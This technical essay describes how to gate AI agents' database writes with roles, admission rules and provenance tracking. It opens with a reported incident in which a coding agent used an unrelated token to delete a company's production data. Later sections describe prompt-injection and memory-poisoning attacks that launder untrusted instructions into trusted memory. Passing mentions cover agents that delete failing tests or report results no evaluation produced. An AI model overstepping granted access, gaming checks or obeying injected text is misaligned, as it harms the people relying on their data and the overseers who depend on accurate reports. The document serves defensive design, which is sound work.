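Database roles also can't protect data from somebody who can delete the disk that holds it. This happened to PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, on 24 April 2026 (the date is from AI Incident Database's *Railway API*). Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor, a coding agent running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume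 at Railway, the company's hosting provider. In an unrelated file it found an access token that PocketOS had created for adding and removing web domains. It used that token to send a single request, which in nine seconds deleted the production volume and, by Crane's account, its backups.

PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules. The one Crane quotes forbids destructive *git* commands unless the user asks for them, so it didn't literally cover storage volumes. A better-worded rule might have changed what the model did, but it would not have reduced the token's permissions. The model generated the "confession" in Crane's title afterwards, when he asked for an explanation, so the text is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

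Reports differ on whether Railway recovered the data. Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, when PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup and Railway couldn't say whether it could recover the rest. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab states that Railway recovered the database and that the customer has all its data. Tom's Hardware also reported a restoration "apparently in full". Techzine reported that the data from recent months could not be fully recovered, but this probably describes the situation before the recovery. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters, and the deletion made the ordinary backups look unavailable in its interface.

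A record-level gate on bookings would not have stopped any of this, because the agent submitted no record for it to check. The database's roles would not have helped either, since the request went to Railway's storage system and never passed through the database.

A token limited to staging could not have deleted the production volume. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict tokens, but Abdelwahab disagrees. He lists tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and customers can limit project tokens to one environment. The token in the file had access to the whole account, and he concedes that Railway's process didn't make the choice obvious. However, the token types he lists restrict where a token works, not which operations it allows. If PocketOS needed to manage domains in production, even a project token might have been able to delete the volume there. The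 token should not have had permission to delete volumes.

Railway has since made deletions through its programming interface reversible for 48 hours, as deletions through its dashboard already were, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026). Another customer had already lost a volume on 13 April because of this difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explained that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion within that window. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so the window would have closed on Sunday afternoon.

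Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server, an interface with a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens, and claims that an agent using it cannot "go rogue". This is true at most of requests that go through that server. An agent that can run shell commands and read an old token from the disk can still call the ordinary interface, as the agent at PocketOS did.

### An audit to run

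The audit has to cover every principal, meaning every person, program or token that can act on the data. It starts in the database, where an administrator can list the logins with write access to a committed table.

```sql
SELECT l.rolname AS login_name, r.rolname AS through_role, c.relname AS table_name
FROM pg_class c
JOIN pg_roles r
  ON r.oid = c.relowner
  OR has_table_privilege(r.oid, c.oid, 'INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE, TRUNCATE')
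  OR has_any_column_privilege(r.oid, c.oid, 'INSERT, UPDATE')
JOIN pg_roles l ON pg_has_role(l.oid, r.oid, 'MEMBER')
WHERE c.relnamespace = 'ledger'::regnamespace
  AND c.relkind IN ('r', 'p')
  AND l.rolcanlogin;
```

The result includes superusers, owners and logins that get their access through another role. In the invoice example, it should list only the administrators and the sender, and the sender only for the outbox. The result doesn't show who can call a function that writes on the caller's behalf, so the administrator also needs the function check from the table above.

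The next step is to try a direct write as each producer, from the machine where it runs and with the credentials it really uses.

```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO ledger.payments DEFAULT VALUES;
ROLLBACK;
```

The test passes only if PostgreSQL returns "permission denied". An error about a missing amount counts as a failure, because it means the login has permission to insert. The tester should then submit an ordinary proposal with the same login and check that it arrives, to confirm that a broken login didn't cause the denial.

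On a disposable copy of the database, the tester repeats the attempt with UPDATE, DELETE and TRUNCATE, tries to become the owner with `SET ROLE ledger_owner`, and tries to set `session_replication_role` to `replica`. Each attempt needs its own transaction because PostgreSQL rejects every later command in a transaction after an error.

The last step is to check for access outside the database. Using the producer's operating-system account, the tester searches every file and environment variable that the account can read for passwords and tokens. The tester looks up what each one permits, then tries to use it to delete a test volume and a test backup. At PocketOS, this search would have found a token that was meant for managing web domains but could also delete the production database.

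## Writing the admission rules

Once every write has to go through the gate, the committed store is only as sound as the gate's rules. Chang and Geng set out the admission procedure of *Mnemosyne* in five steps:

1. Parse the proposal. Check whose data it concerns, whether its identifying keys are new, and which part of the data it affects (its *conflict scope*).
2. Read the current state, leaving out cancelled records and rejected proposals.
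3. Apply the rules on state changes, outdated assumptions and dependencies. If the proposal repairs a fault, check that it doesn't destroy the evidence of the fault.
4. Handle proposals with overlapping scopes one at a time, or reject them.
5. Append the record and update the state in one operation, or store the reason for rejection.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* uses a similar sequence, checking format, then the authenticity of the evidence, then current state, and finally whether the evidence belongs to this exact action. Neither procedure has a separate step for arithmetic, but payments need one. The table lists the rules for order 17 in the sequence the gate should run them.

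| Rule | For the 2,500 invoice on order 17 | What can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Types | The amount is a positive number with two decimals | Constraint: column type, NOT NULL, CHECK |
| Duplicates | No committed payment has the same supplier and invoice number | Constraint: UNIQUE |
| References | Order 17 exists and belongs to Norrland Paper | Constraint: FOREIGN KEY |
| State change | The order is open, and the invoice is moving from "approved" to "paid" | Query for the current status |
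| Total | All payments on the order, including this one, come to at most 10,000 | Query over other rows |
| Dependencies | R. Osei approved the invoice and has not withdrawn the approval | History of approvals |
| Conflicts | No other payment on order 17 is going through at the same moment | Lock on the order |

### Types, keys and references

PostgreSQL can enforce the first three rules from the definition of the payments table.

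```sql
CREATE TABLE ledger.payments (
  id          bigint GENERATED ALWAYS AS IDENTITY PRIMARY KEY,
  order_no    integer NOT NULL,
  supplier_id integer NOT NULL,
  invoice_no  text    NOT NULL,
  amount      numeric(12,2) NOT NULL CHECK (amount > 0),
  approval_id bigint  NOT NULL UNIQUE REFERENCES ledger.approvals,
  source_doc  text    NOT NULL REFERENCES ledger.documents,
  UNIQUE (supplier_id, invoice_no),
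  FOREIGN KEY (order_no, supplier_id)
    REFERENCES ledger.orders (order_no, supplier_id)
);
```

The gate function should still test each rule before it inserts the row, so it can return a verdict instead of a database error. The constraints catch mistakes in the function.

The amount column needs a NOT NULL constraint as well as a CHECK. According to *SQL Constraint and Assertion*, a reference chapter on standard SQL, a CHECK fails only if its condition is false. If the amount is missing, "amount > 0" is neither true nor false, so the row passes. PostgreSQL rounds a number to fit its column, so the function should test for two decimal places before it converts the value. Otherwise, 2500.005 becomes 2500.01 without warning.

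The duplicate rule stops a company from paying the same invoice twice on a 20,000 order, which was possible without it. The rule's key has to identify the debt, so for invoices it is the supplier plus the number the supplier printed on the invoice. This means the model now has to submit a sixth field. The proposal's own number can't serve as the key because every resubmission gets a new one, and the archive number fails if somebody scans the same invoice twice. In an example from Chang and Geng, an agent tries to charge a hotel deposit a second time under a new payment-provider key, and the gate rejects the charge because that booking already has a deposit payment.

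If a proposal repeats a committed payment exactly, the gate can return the existing payment's number and add nothing, as *Mnemosyne* does. A producer that lost the first confirmation can then get the number by retrying. If the key matches but the amount differs, the gate should reject the proposal. A company that pays some invoices in instalments needs an instalment number in the key. The gate must take that number from an agreed schedule, because otherwise a model could make a duplicate look new by labelling it instalment 2.

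The composite foreign key checks that the order exists and that it belongs to this supplier. The gate fills in `approval_id` itself after finding the approval, and the UNIQUE constraint on that column stops one approval from covering two payments.

### State changes and totals

Suppose an invoice can be received, approved, disputed or paid. Only an approved invoice may become paid, and a disputed one must first return to approved. A CHECK constraint can restrict the status column to these four values, but it tests only the new row. It would accept a change from "disputed" to "paid", so the gate has to read the old status. Chang and Geng generate checks on such changes from a table of the permitted ones. To add an operation, a programmer adds a line to the table instead of writing another check.

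The order limit needs other rows. PostgreSQL and most other databases restrict a CHECK to a single row, as Kalumin and Deshpande (2026) explain in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, a proposal to move more rules into databases. The gate can run a query instead:

```sql
SELECT (coalesce(sum(amount), 0) + 2500.00 <= 10000.00) IS TRUE
FROM ledger.payments
WHERE order_no = 17;
```

`coalesce` turns a missing sum into zero. Without it, the sum for an order with no payments is null, and a rule such as "reject if the total exceeds the limit" would never reject an order's first payment, however large. It is safer to write each rule as a condition that must be true. If the company can reverse payments, the query must also leave out reversed ones.

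Another method is to keep a running total of payments in each order's row. A CHECK can then compare that total with the order's value because both are in one row. The gate must update the total whenever it adds a payment, and the nightly job should compare the total with the actual sum of the payments.

Some databases let you declare rules that span rows or tables. PostgreSQL's EXCLUDE constraint, for example, can prevent two price agreements with the same supplier from covering overlapping periods. Standard SQL has included general assertions since 1992, but Kalumin and Deshpande know of only one major database that supports them, Oracle's, and they note significant limits. Oracle added the command in release 23.26.1. One of Oracle's examples requires every parent row to have at least one child, and the same kind of rule could require every invoice to have at least one line.

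A proposed payment may rest on a balance the model read hours ago. The gate should test whether the payment fits the current balance, not reject the payment just because the balance has changed. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) compared these approaches for agents that write to shared systems. In one setting, with 400 writes per method, 9.2% of unguarded writes were unsafe. A guard that blocked a write after any change to the shared state let no unsafe writes through but wrongly blocked 95.2% of the writes. A guard that rechecked only the condition each write needed made neither kind of error in that setting.

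### Dependencies, repairs and conflicts

A foreign key shows only that an approval exists. Chang and Geng also require any record that a proposal depends on to be committed and still in force. If an approver withdraws an approval, an append-only table keeps the original row and adds the withdrawal as a new entry. The foreign key still passes, so the gate also has to check later entries for a withdrawal.

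*Mnemosyne* also rejects a cancellation if a record still in force depends on the one to be cancelled. If the company has already paid the invoice, withdrawing the approval would leave a payment that nobody has approved. The company would have to reverse the payment before withdrawing the approval.

Repairs need their own rule because the easiest way to clear an alarm is to remove it. Chang and Geng give the example of a coding agent that deletes failing tests so that the test run succeeds. In the payments system, the nightly job might flag order 17 as overpaid, and a model asked to fix the problem might propose deleting the flag. Under Chang and Geng's rule, the gate admits a repair only if it can confirm that the fault is gone or if the evidence stays in force and readable. A proposal to raise the value of order 17 until the payments fit could still pass, so changes to an order's value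 need a separate approval rule.

Two proposals can each be valid but incompatible with each other. If order 17 has 3,000 remaining and two invoices for 2,000 each arrive together, the gate can accept either one but not both. It must treat the order as a single scope and use a lock to finish one payment before it checks the other. *Mnemosyne* reads the scope from the proposal, and its guarantee depends on the declared scopes covering every possible conflict. For payments, working out the scope from the gate's own tables is safer. If orders 17 and 18 draw on the same department's budget, the scope has to include that budget.

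### Making verdicts repeatable

*Confining Nondeterminism* (2026), a design for automated research systems, requires each runtime to depend only on fixed inputs, so that running it again produces identical files. A write gate likewise has to save anything a rule reads other than the proposal, the stored state and the rule version.

The rule version must cover the settings as well as the code. If the finance department raises the tolerance for freight charges from 2% to 3%, the code stays the same but verdicts change. The log entry should therefore identify the exact text of the function and the settings in force.

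Time is the most common hidden input. Standard SQL doesn't allow a CHECK to compare a column with today's date, because the result can change overnight. PostgreSQL accepts such a CHECK, but restoring a backup the next day can fail on rows that used to pass. Rules about deadlines belong in the gate function, which should read the clock once, save the time in the log and use that value for every rule.

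When the gate reads the clock also matters. PostgreSQL's `now()` returns the time at which the transaction began, so if the transaction then waits a minute for a lock, that time is a minute out of date. `clock_timestamp()` returns the actual time. *ZeroGate* (2026), a gate for agents' actions, reads the clock only after it has the write lock. In one of its tests, another process held the lock until a signed permission had expired, and the waiting gate then refused the action.

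Amounts need exact decimal arithmetic. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, 0.10 plus 0.20 is slightly more than 0.30, so two payments that exactly use up an order could fail the limit check. PostgreSQL's `numeric` type avoids this. Units can cause similar trouble. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes a rule checker for railway data that multiplies decimal values by 100, so a minimum distance of five metres becomes 500. Early versions of the distance rules failed because they used unscaled values or the wrong type.

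Text needs to be converted to a standard form before the gate compares it. A UNIQUE constraint treats "88120" and "88120" with a trailing space as different invoice numbers, and "ö" can be encoded in two ways that look the same on screen. The function should trim and standardise the invoice number, and identify suppliers by number instead of by name.

A rule that calls an outside service can give a different verdict when the service is down. *Models as Governed Interfaces for AI-Native MBSE* (Gower, Henshaw and Ji, 2026) proposes rules for AI contributions to engineering models. One of them admits a safety-critical value only if the link to its evidence works at commit. An outage at the site holding the evidence would then block a valid entry. The gate can avoid this by reading a stored copy, as it does with the invoice totals.

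A query can also make the verdict nondeterministic. If two approvals match an invoice and the rule takes the first row returned, the verdict may change between runs, because PostgreSQL doesn't guarantee any row order unless the query specifies one. The rule should sort the rows or treat the match as ambiguous.

A deterministic rule may still depend on a value that the record's writer controls. *MemTX*, a memory system for AI agents by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), admits a record only if the writer's stated confidence is at least 0.6 or the source has an authority weight of at least 0.9. A model can therefore pass the confidence test by writing 0.6. The researchers treat the rule as a lightweight first defence and add three further checks. *ZeroGate* replaces the caller's claims about quotas and stored state with values from its own database, and a payments gate should replace claims about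 balances in the same way.

### Verdicts, reasons and quarantine

The gate should run every rule it can and then combine the results. Suppose an invoice for 800 arrives when order 17 has 500 left, and the invoice's scan is missing from the archive. A gate that stops at the missing scan would defer the proposal, and somebody would look for the scan before the gate rejected the payment for exceeding the limit. If the gate also runs the limit rule, it can reject the proposal at once.

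The order of the rules can change the verdict if a rule resolves a conflict between records. *MemTX* first rejects a record if a competing record has been committed since the snapshot it was based on, and only then compares the authority of the sources. If it compared authority first, an outdated record from a senior source could overwrite a newer correction.

Each rejection needs a reason that a program can read. *Mnemosyne* gives reasons such as `repair_radius_exceeded:2>1`, which means that a repair touched two steps where the limit was one. For the 800 invoice, the log entry could contain this:

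```json
{"verdict": "reject", "rule": "order_limit", "rule_version": "2026-10-01",
 "order": 17, "committed": "9500.00", "proposed": "800.00", "limit": "10000.00"}
```

An auditor can use these values to check the sum, and a program can use them to count how often each rule fails. The producer may need only the rule's name.

A proposal in quarantine should have no effect on other decisions. In *MemTX*, records that fail a commit check stay hidden from ordinary reads, so later records can't cite them as sources. A waiting payment shouldn't reduce the order's balance. When the missing scan or approval arrives, the gate has to run all the rules again, because other payments may have used up the balance in the meantime. Each waiting proposal needs a person responsible for it and a deadline after which the gate rejects it.

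Designers disagree about how much to quarantine. Li and colleagues quarantine records that fail a check. These include contradictory records from equally trusted sources, which wait for a user to decide. Gower and colleagues would quarantine every signed contribution from an AI and reject unsigned ones. To release an entry, they require a review record with the reviewer's name, the decision and the date, and the reviewer can't be the proposer. For less critical entries, they would allow release under a standing policy with spot checks. Without that exception, a company with thousands of small invoices would be back to having staff review every row.

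A new rule may reject legitimate payments that its author didn't think of. Kalumin and Deshpande propose running it first in alert mode, where it reports violations without blocking anything, and letting it block writes once the reports support doing so. For a rule that an invoice can't predate its order, a few weeks of alerts would show how often staff create the order after the invoice arrives.

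### Is this ordinary input validation?

The gate uses ordinary database validation, with constraints, queries and a stored function. Chang and Geng argue, however, that conventional checks miss the faults that matter most in generated records, and they ran two comparisons to support this.

The larger one is an audit of 14 cases. Four are valid operations, four contain faults that conventional checks target, and six contain "semantic hazards", such as outdated plans and repairs that destroy evidence. The conventional checks were format and state checks, duplicate keys, timers, local rules for undoing steps, and a self-check by the proposer. They stopped the four conventional faults but admitted all six semantic hazards. *Mnemosyne* rejected all ten bad cases and admitted the four valid ones.

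The smaller comparison ran on Temporal, a widely used program for running multi-step jobs that must survive crashes. Chang and Geng put four cases through a real Temporal worker connected to a test server, and stored the results in a SQLite database. One case was a valid repair. The others were an outdated plan, a repair that hid an unresolved fault, and a cancellation that left a record without the one it depended on. Temporal committed all four cases with conventional checks, but only the valid repair with *Mnemosyne*'s admission rules added.

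These results are weak evidence for a new kind of system. The researchers chose hazards that their own rules cover and compared them with a setup that lacked those rules, so the outcome was close to certain in advance. They concede that Temporal isn't defective and that application code could supply the same checks. In a separate assessment of nine hazards, they credit a PostgreSQL-style database with catching two by itself, three more if a programmer writes the rules, and one in part. They list outdated plans among the three it misses, but a PostgreSQL function that reads the current state before inserting a row would catch many outdated plans. The comparisons do show that a team that installs a workflow engine and a format check still has to write the rules about current state, dependencies and evidence.

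A test by Kalumin and Deshpande provides better evidence that the model shouldn't be responsible for applying the rules. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra a university database and asked for SQL that would add or change specific records. Six rules applied; for example, an instructor may advise at most five students. Each model wrote SQL five times for each rule, for a total of 60 trials. When the prompt left out the rules, none of the 60 answers contained a check.

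The researchers then repeated the trials with all six rules in the prompt. In 40 answers, a write that broke the rule would change no rows and raise no error. A producer that didn't count the changed rows could then report a payment that never happened. Another 15 answers raised an error, four had no check and one was empty. Only one of the 60 used PostgreSQL's general protection against simultaneous writes. The test was small, and the researchers judged the SQL by reading it. Still, once a rule is correct in the gate, it no longer depends on the model writing a correct check every time.

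### Stating what the rules cover

Chang and Geng expect most rules to come from an application's existing declarations, such as its list of permitted state changes, and only a small minority to be written by hand. For payments, though, the handwritten rules include the order limit and the approval rules, which protect the most money. Someone has to decide which of these rules the gate needs.

The eight constraints of Gower and colleagues are a useful checklist because they come from a different field. The right-hand column applies each one to invoices.

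| A write needs | Invoice counterpart |
|---|---|
| A source for each value, and for each number a formula or a marker that its derivation is still open | The amount cites INV-2231 |
| A status from a fixed list | The invoice has one of four statuses |
| An author, date and reason for lowering a status | Moving an invoice from "approved" to "disputed" needs a reason |
| Full provenance and a working evidence link for safety-critical values | A large payment needs a readable scan |
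| A signature on anything an AI wrote, which then goes into quarantine | The database records which login submitted the proposal |
| A review by somebody other than the proposer before release | R. Osei approves the invoice |
| No circular derivations | A credit note can't cite a payment that cites the same note |
| Identifiers that match exactly one live item, with no conflicting claims | "Order 17" matches one order |

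The order limit compares a value with a requirement, but none of the eight constraints does. Gower and colleagues examined a public engineering model of the Apollo 11 mission, in which the rocket's first stage has five engines of 6,770 kilonewtons each. Their combined thrust is 33.85 meganewtons, but the model requires at least 34.5, and nothing in it flags the shortfall. The eight constraints would make an author record where each number came from, but they would not detect the shortfall. Gower and colleagues state that their rules guarantee structure and not correctness, and they have not yet built or tested the write side.

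Lecomte and Germain give a good example of how to report which rules a program can't check. They work at CLEARSY, a French company that checks data for the European train control system, such as the positions of track beacons and the speed limits sent to trains. They collected 147 rules from four of the system's specifications and sorted them by whether their program could check them.

| Kind of rule | Number | Can the program check it? |
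|---|---|---|
| Track geometry | 43 | Yes |
| Content of beacon messages | 45 | No, it would have to decode the full messages |
| Behaviour on board the train | 30 | No, it would have to simulate the train's computer |
| Operating procedures | 19 | No, the track data don't contain them |
| Encoding of messages | 10 | No, the encoding equipment and a separate test campaign cover them |

The full list has 147 rules, of which 43 are within reach. The team has written 22 of those 43, or 15% of the full list. It has also written 60 rules from engineering practice and internal consistency checks, for a total of 82. Reporting only that total would make the work sound far more complete than it is.

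The program reports whether each rule passed, failed or had no relevant data to check. On a test track with planted errors, 28 of 42 rules passed, seven failed and seven had no data. One of the rules without data limits the length of a type of track loop, and the test track had no loops. Each failure matched a planted error. This confirms that the rules run, but real data would better test how many errors they find.

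A payments team can make the same kind of list from its purchasing policy. It would list "the total stays within the order" as a check already written, and might list "the unit price matches the supplier's contract" as possible but unwritten. "The supplier delivered what it billed" would be impossible to check until the warehouse enters its counts in the database.

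## Checking where each value came from

A model can satisfy *MemTX*'s confidence rule by entering 0.6 in the confidence field. Any rule, including one about approvals, has the same weakness if it checks a field the model fills in.

### One approval rule, two sources

Suppose every payment needs approval from somebody with a high enough spending limit. A careless version of the rule checks the name in the proposal:

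```sql
SELECT EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM ledger.staff
  WHERE name = 'R. Osei' AND approval_limit >= 2500.00
);
```

R. Osei may approve up to 5,000, so the query returns true even if the model copied the name from an unrelated email. A supplier could exploit the rule by printing "Approved: R. Osei" on its invoices for the model to copy.

A better version ignores the typed name and looks for an approval:

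```sql
SELECT a.id, a.approver_id
FROM ledger.approvals a
JOIN ledger.staff s ON s.id = a.approver_id
WHERE a.source_doc = 'INV-2231'
  AND a.supplier_id = 4
  AND a.order_no = 17
  AND a.amount = 2500.00
  AND s.approval_limit >= 2500.00;
```

Only the approvals application can write to this table, and R. Osei has to log in to use the application. If there is no approval, the query returns no rows and the gate defers the proposal, whatever name the model typed.

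The model still supplies the document number, so it could cite an invoice that R. Osei approved for another supplier. The query therefore also compares the supplier, order and amount. If it searched by document number alone, an approval for 90 worth of toner could authorise 2,500 for paper. The rule also depends on who can use the approvals application, because a model that runs inside R. Osei's logged-in browser can approve its own proposals.

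### Choosing a source for each field

*Provenance* is a record of where a value came from and which steps produced it. The designer of a gate has to decide how the gate will establish provenance for each field. There are five main options, listed roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Method | Invoice example | Error that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the value from the source in code | The total in an electronic invoice with labelled fields | The supplier's figure is wrong |
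| Recompute it | The amount left on order 17 | A row used in the calculation is wrong |
| Look it up | The approver, or the supplier's bank account | The table is out of date, or the model gave the wrong key |
| Accept it with a pointer to the source | The total on a scanned invoice | The number is on the page but means something else |
| Store it as the model's claim | The spending category | The model's judgment is wrong |

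A pointer identifies the document, the page and the text the model took the value from. Code can confirm that the text is there and contains the same number. Suppose invoice INV-2231 shows a net amount of 2,000, tax of 500 and a total of 2,500. If the model proposes a payment of 2,000 and points to the net amount, the pointer check passes even though the payment should be 2,500. The gate can catch this error by requiring pointers to all three numbers and checking that the net amount and the tax add up to the proposed payment. For a scanned page, the gate also relies on the software that turned the image into text, which can misread a digit.

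A value stored as a claim can be useful for searches and reports, but rules that release money should not use it. For example, if office supplies need one approval and consulting needs two, a model that sets the category also determines how many approvals the payment needs. The gate should take the category from the order.

The gate can store the method and source next to each value:

```json
{"amount":   {"value": "2500.00", "method": "pointer",
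              "source": "INV-2231", "page": 1, "text": "Total due 2,500.00"},
 "approver": {"value": "R. Osei", "method": "lookup", "source": "approvals/5512"},
 "note":     {"value": "Paper for the March mailing", "method": "model_claim"}}
```

The gate has to fill in `method` itself. Otherwise, a model could label its own guess as a lookup.

### Extracted and inferred fields

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a team that sorted its fields this way. The team's system turns the log of an industrial shift into a structured summary for the next crew. In the first version, the team gave the model the whole log in a single prompt and asked for the whole summary. Every output was valid JSON, but none had content in all the required sections.

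The team then listed every output field in a spreadsheet and checked whether its value already existed in the input, which took hours. More than half of the values did, including timestamps, severity levels and the operators' own descriptions. The team marked those fields as deterministic in a registry and had the model fill in only the rest, such as an event's classification or whether a problem was still open.

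Code now builds each output record from the source record and adds the model's answers, matched by the log entry's identifier. If the model returns a different severity from the one the operator entered, the code keeps the operator's value and logs the mismatch. A payments gate can do the same, and its log would show how often the model returns a different value for a field it should have left alone.

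The new design at first filled all required sections in 47% of cases. Each failure came from a shift in which the operator had logged no system conditions, so the code left a section empty. The team changed the code to report what it had checked and that it had found nothing. This raised the figure to 73%, and further fixes raised it to 100%. Likewise, if an invoice has no order number, the record should contain "no order number on pages 1 to 2", so that a reader can tell a missing number from a failed extraction.

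These percentages come from 15 synthetic logs, and they measure whether the sections have content, not whether the model classified anything correctly. A final step prompts the model to link each conclusion to its source records, and Microsoft calls this the least validated part of the system. The team's task was easier than reading invoices because the logs had labelled fields that code could copy. A company that receives scans has to use pointers for many of the same kinds of value.

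### Results that must come from a run

Some values don't exist in any source until somebody computes them. *Confining Nondeterminism* gives the example of a research agent that reports 94% accuracy for an image classifier when no evaluation has run. Even if the agent has run an evaluation, it may report a different number from the result, because nothing forces its text to match the output.

The paper's solution is an *evidence gate*, which accepts new entries to the project's record only from executed steps. The model cannot write to the record. A figure of 94% in the model's output can become a note outside the record or a request to add an evaluation step. If it becomes a request, the system runs the step and records the result. A payments gate likewise calculates an order's balance itself.

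The paper argues that under this design the model can be wrong about what to try next but never about what was computed. This is true only in a narrow sense, because the model may also write the code that runs. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher interrupts an agent halfway through a change, when the training script uses a new data split but the evaluation script still uses the old one. Both scripts run normally, but the evaluation includes images from the training set. An accuracy figure from this run would be meaningless but would still pass the evidence gate. For payments, people should write and review the calculation, and the model should supply only its inputs.

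The design does make such errors easier to clean up. Each result is stored with the exact versions of the code and data that produced it, so the researcher can list every figure that depends on the faulty evaluation. The design is still a proposal, because the prototype and its results have been deferred to a longer paper.

### How untrusted text gains authority

Provenance is easy to lose when a model summarises text. Suppose an email that appears to come from Norrland Paper announces a new bank account. A model summarises the week's correspondence and stores the note "Norrland Paper's account ends in 4410". A month later, another model reads the note and proposes a change to the supplier table. The note looks like an established fact, although its only source is an email that anyone could have sent.

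Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) give an example of what they call *provenance laundering* in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*. A web page tells an agent to "resume workflow PM-A011" in future tasks. The agent's memory system summarizes this as one of the user's workflows, and a later session acts on it. The summary contains no suspicious wording for a filter to catch.

In one test, six small and medium-sized open models summarised text from simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. In at least 95.8% of the malicious cases, the summary presented outside content as the user's own history, an established workflow or a confirmation. The models were instructed to write helpful memories but not to track sources, so this rate may be higher than in a more careful system. Depending on the model, only 5% to 49% of the attacks led to the harmful action. A company that counted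 only successful attacks would therefore miss most of the falsely trusted notes in its store.

Checks on the text did poorly. In scenarios built from recorded agent runs, a content filter let 51.8% of attacks through and blocked 22.7% of legitimate actions. The researchers also tried inferring each memory's origin from its wording, but a strict version blocked every legitimate action and a permissive one let through 98.4% of attacks.

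### The least-trusted-source rule

The remedy that Xu and colleagues propose is to record the source when text arrives and never let a summary raise its authority. They rank sources from least to most trusted: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, confirmed by the user, and system. For a claim $q$ supported by a set of sources $\text{supp}(q)$, the rule is

$$\text{auth}(q) \preceq \min_{o \in \text{supp}(q)} \text{auth}(o).$$

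A claim has no more authority than its least trusted source. If the account number comes from both the email and an old note in the user's history, it counts as external. Only an event that the platform itself has recorded, such as a user's confirmation, can raise the claim's authority. The confirmation has to match the user, the target, the kind of action and its scope.

The rule applies to each claim separately. A summary might state that order 17 is worth 10,000, which came from the orders table, and that the supplier's account ends in 4410, which came from the email. The order's value keeps its authority even though the same summary includes a claim from the email. To connect a claim with an action, the gate first looks for explicit memory identifiers and then matches targets such as account numbers. When several memories match, it keeps them all and uses the lowest level among them.

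Output from a trusted tool isn't necessarily trustworthy. The company's document archive may return INV-2231 exactly as it arrived, but the supplier wrote the contents, so they still count as external.

The system allows reading and searching based on external text alone, but it requires the user's confirmation for payments, password changes and other actions with outside effects. In tests, the gate blocked all 629 malicious scenarios taken from recorded runs. On 3,680 web pages adapted from a public test set, attacks succeeded 60.9% of the time with a prompt filter and never with the provenance gate.

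These zeros were almost certain in advance, because the malicious cases had no confirmation by definition, the gate requires one, and the test supplied correct labels. The tests with damaged labels are more informative. When the researchers forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. When they mislabelled 10% of the risky actions as mere reading, 11.2% succeeded. Removing the provenance from 20% of the memories let no attacks through but cut the success rate of legitimate actions to 81.4%, so a missing label would delay the company's work rather than lose it money, as a false one can.

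### Lineage graphs

The least-trusted-source rule needs a list of the sources behind each claim. That is easy when a value has a pointer, but a free-text summary may draw on anything the model read. *MemLineage* handles this by building a graph. When an agent writes a memory, the system draws an edge to it from each memory in the model's context and gives the edge a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so a higher number means less trust. A new memory $c$ gets the highest number among its parents $p$ whose edges exceed a threshold $\tau$:

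$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p:\; w(p,c) > \tau} \text{trust}(p).$$

By induction, an untrusted label survives any number of summaries if every edge on the path exceeds the threshold. Whether the label survives therefore depends on how the weights are set. The simplest method gives every memory in the context a weight of 1. The alternatives are to ask a second model how much each parent influenced the text, or to take the weights from the attention values of the model that wrote it.

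The label can be lost if the judge becomes less certain with each summary. If the first edge has a weight of 0.9 and each later one is 0.7 times the one before, the fifth has a weight of $0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.216$. With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth summary has no parent above the threshold, so the system treats it as trusted by default. The researchers show that the label can also be lost when an agent fails to declare a parent, or when an attacker lowers an edge's weight to 0.20 by surrounding the bad text with trusted material. Stricter settings prevent these failures, but one of them also blocks direct reminders from the user, because reminders have no parents.

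A payments gate should use a weight of 1 for everything the model read. A learned judge would make the verdict depend on a model again, and excessive caution does little harm if the important fields come from lookups.

*MemLineage* also has rules for individual parameters, which limit that drawback further. The recipient of a transfer may come from a trusted bill or a new request by the user, but not from an outside to-do note, even if the model has read all three. A rule that blocked any action with untrusted text in context allowed none of 13 test actions that mixed trusted and untrusted material. The parameter rules blocked all 13 attacker-supplied values and still allowed nine of the actions, some with the attacker's value replaced by one from a trusted source.

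The researchers also ran six banking attacks from AgentDojo, a public test suite for AI agents, on an agent they had told to trust tool outputs. All six attacks succeeded without a defence, and none succeeded with *MemLineage*. Refusing bad transfers let the agent finish two of the six original tasks, while replacing bad values let it finish four. In a real payments system, somebody should check each replaced value, because a supplier may really have changed banks.

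A label can also get lost through an ordinary programming bug. *PerMIT* reports that, in tests of other defences, one policy meant to block all leaks let four attacks through. The email search tool marked the session as untrusted in one component, but the email sending tool checked another, which still listed the session as trusted. Keeping each label in the same database row as its value makes this kind of mismatch less likely.

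### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a short code that a program computes from a record and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that the record hasn't changed since somebody with the secret key signed it. It doesn't show that the record is true or that the signer knew where its contents came from.

*MemLineage* tests its system and one that only checks signatures against three scripted attacks. Checking signatures stopped the attack in which an outsider without a registered key planted a memory. It failed to stop the other two, because the agent itself had stored the harmful text and signed it with its own valid key. The note about Norrland Paper's new account would pass a signature check for the same reason.

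Maxwell (2026), in *Epistemic Guard*, makes the signature carry the type of source. His software, a Python library for AI agents, has seven source classes, and five of them may enter its database:

- statements by the user
- values the user has confirmed
- verified tool results
- logical assertions
- inferences

The two excluded classes are the model's narration and untrusted text from tools. The library has no function for signing either, so the database rejects them for lack of a valid signature.

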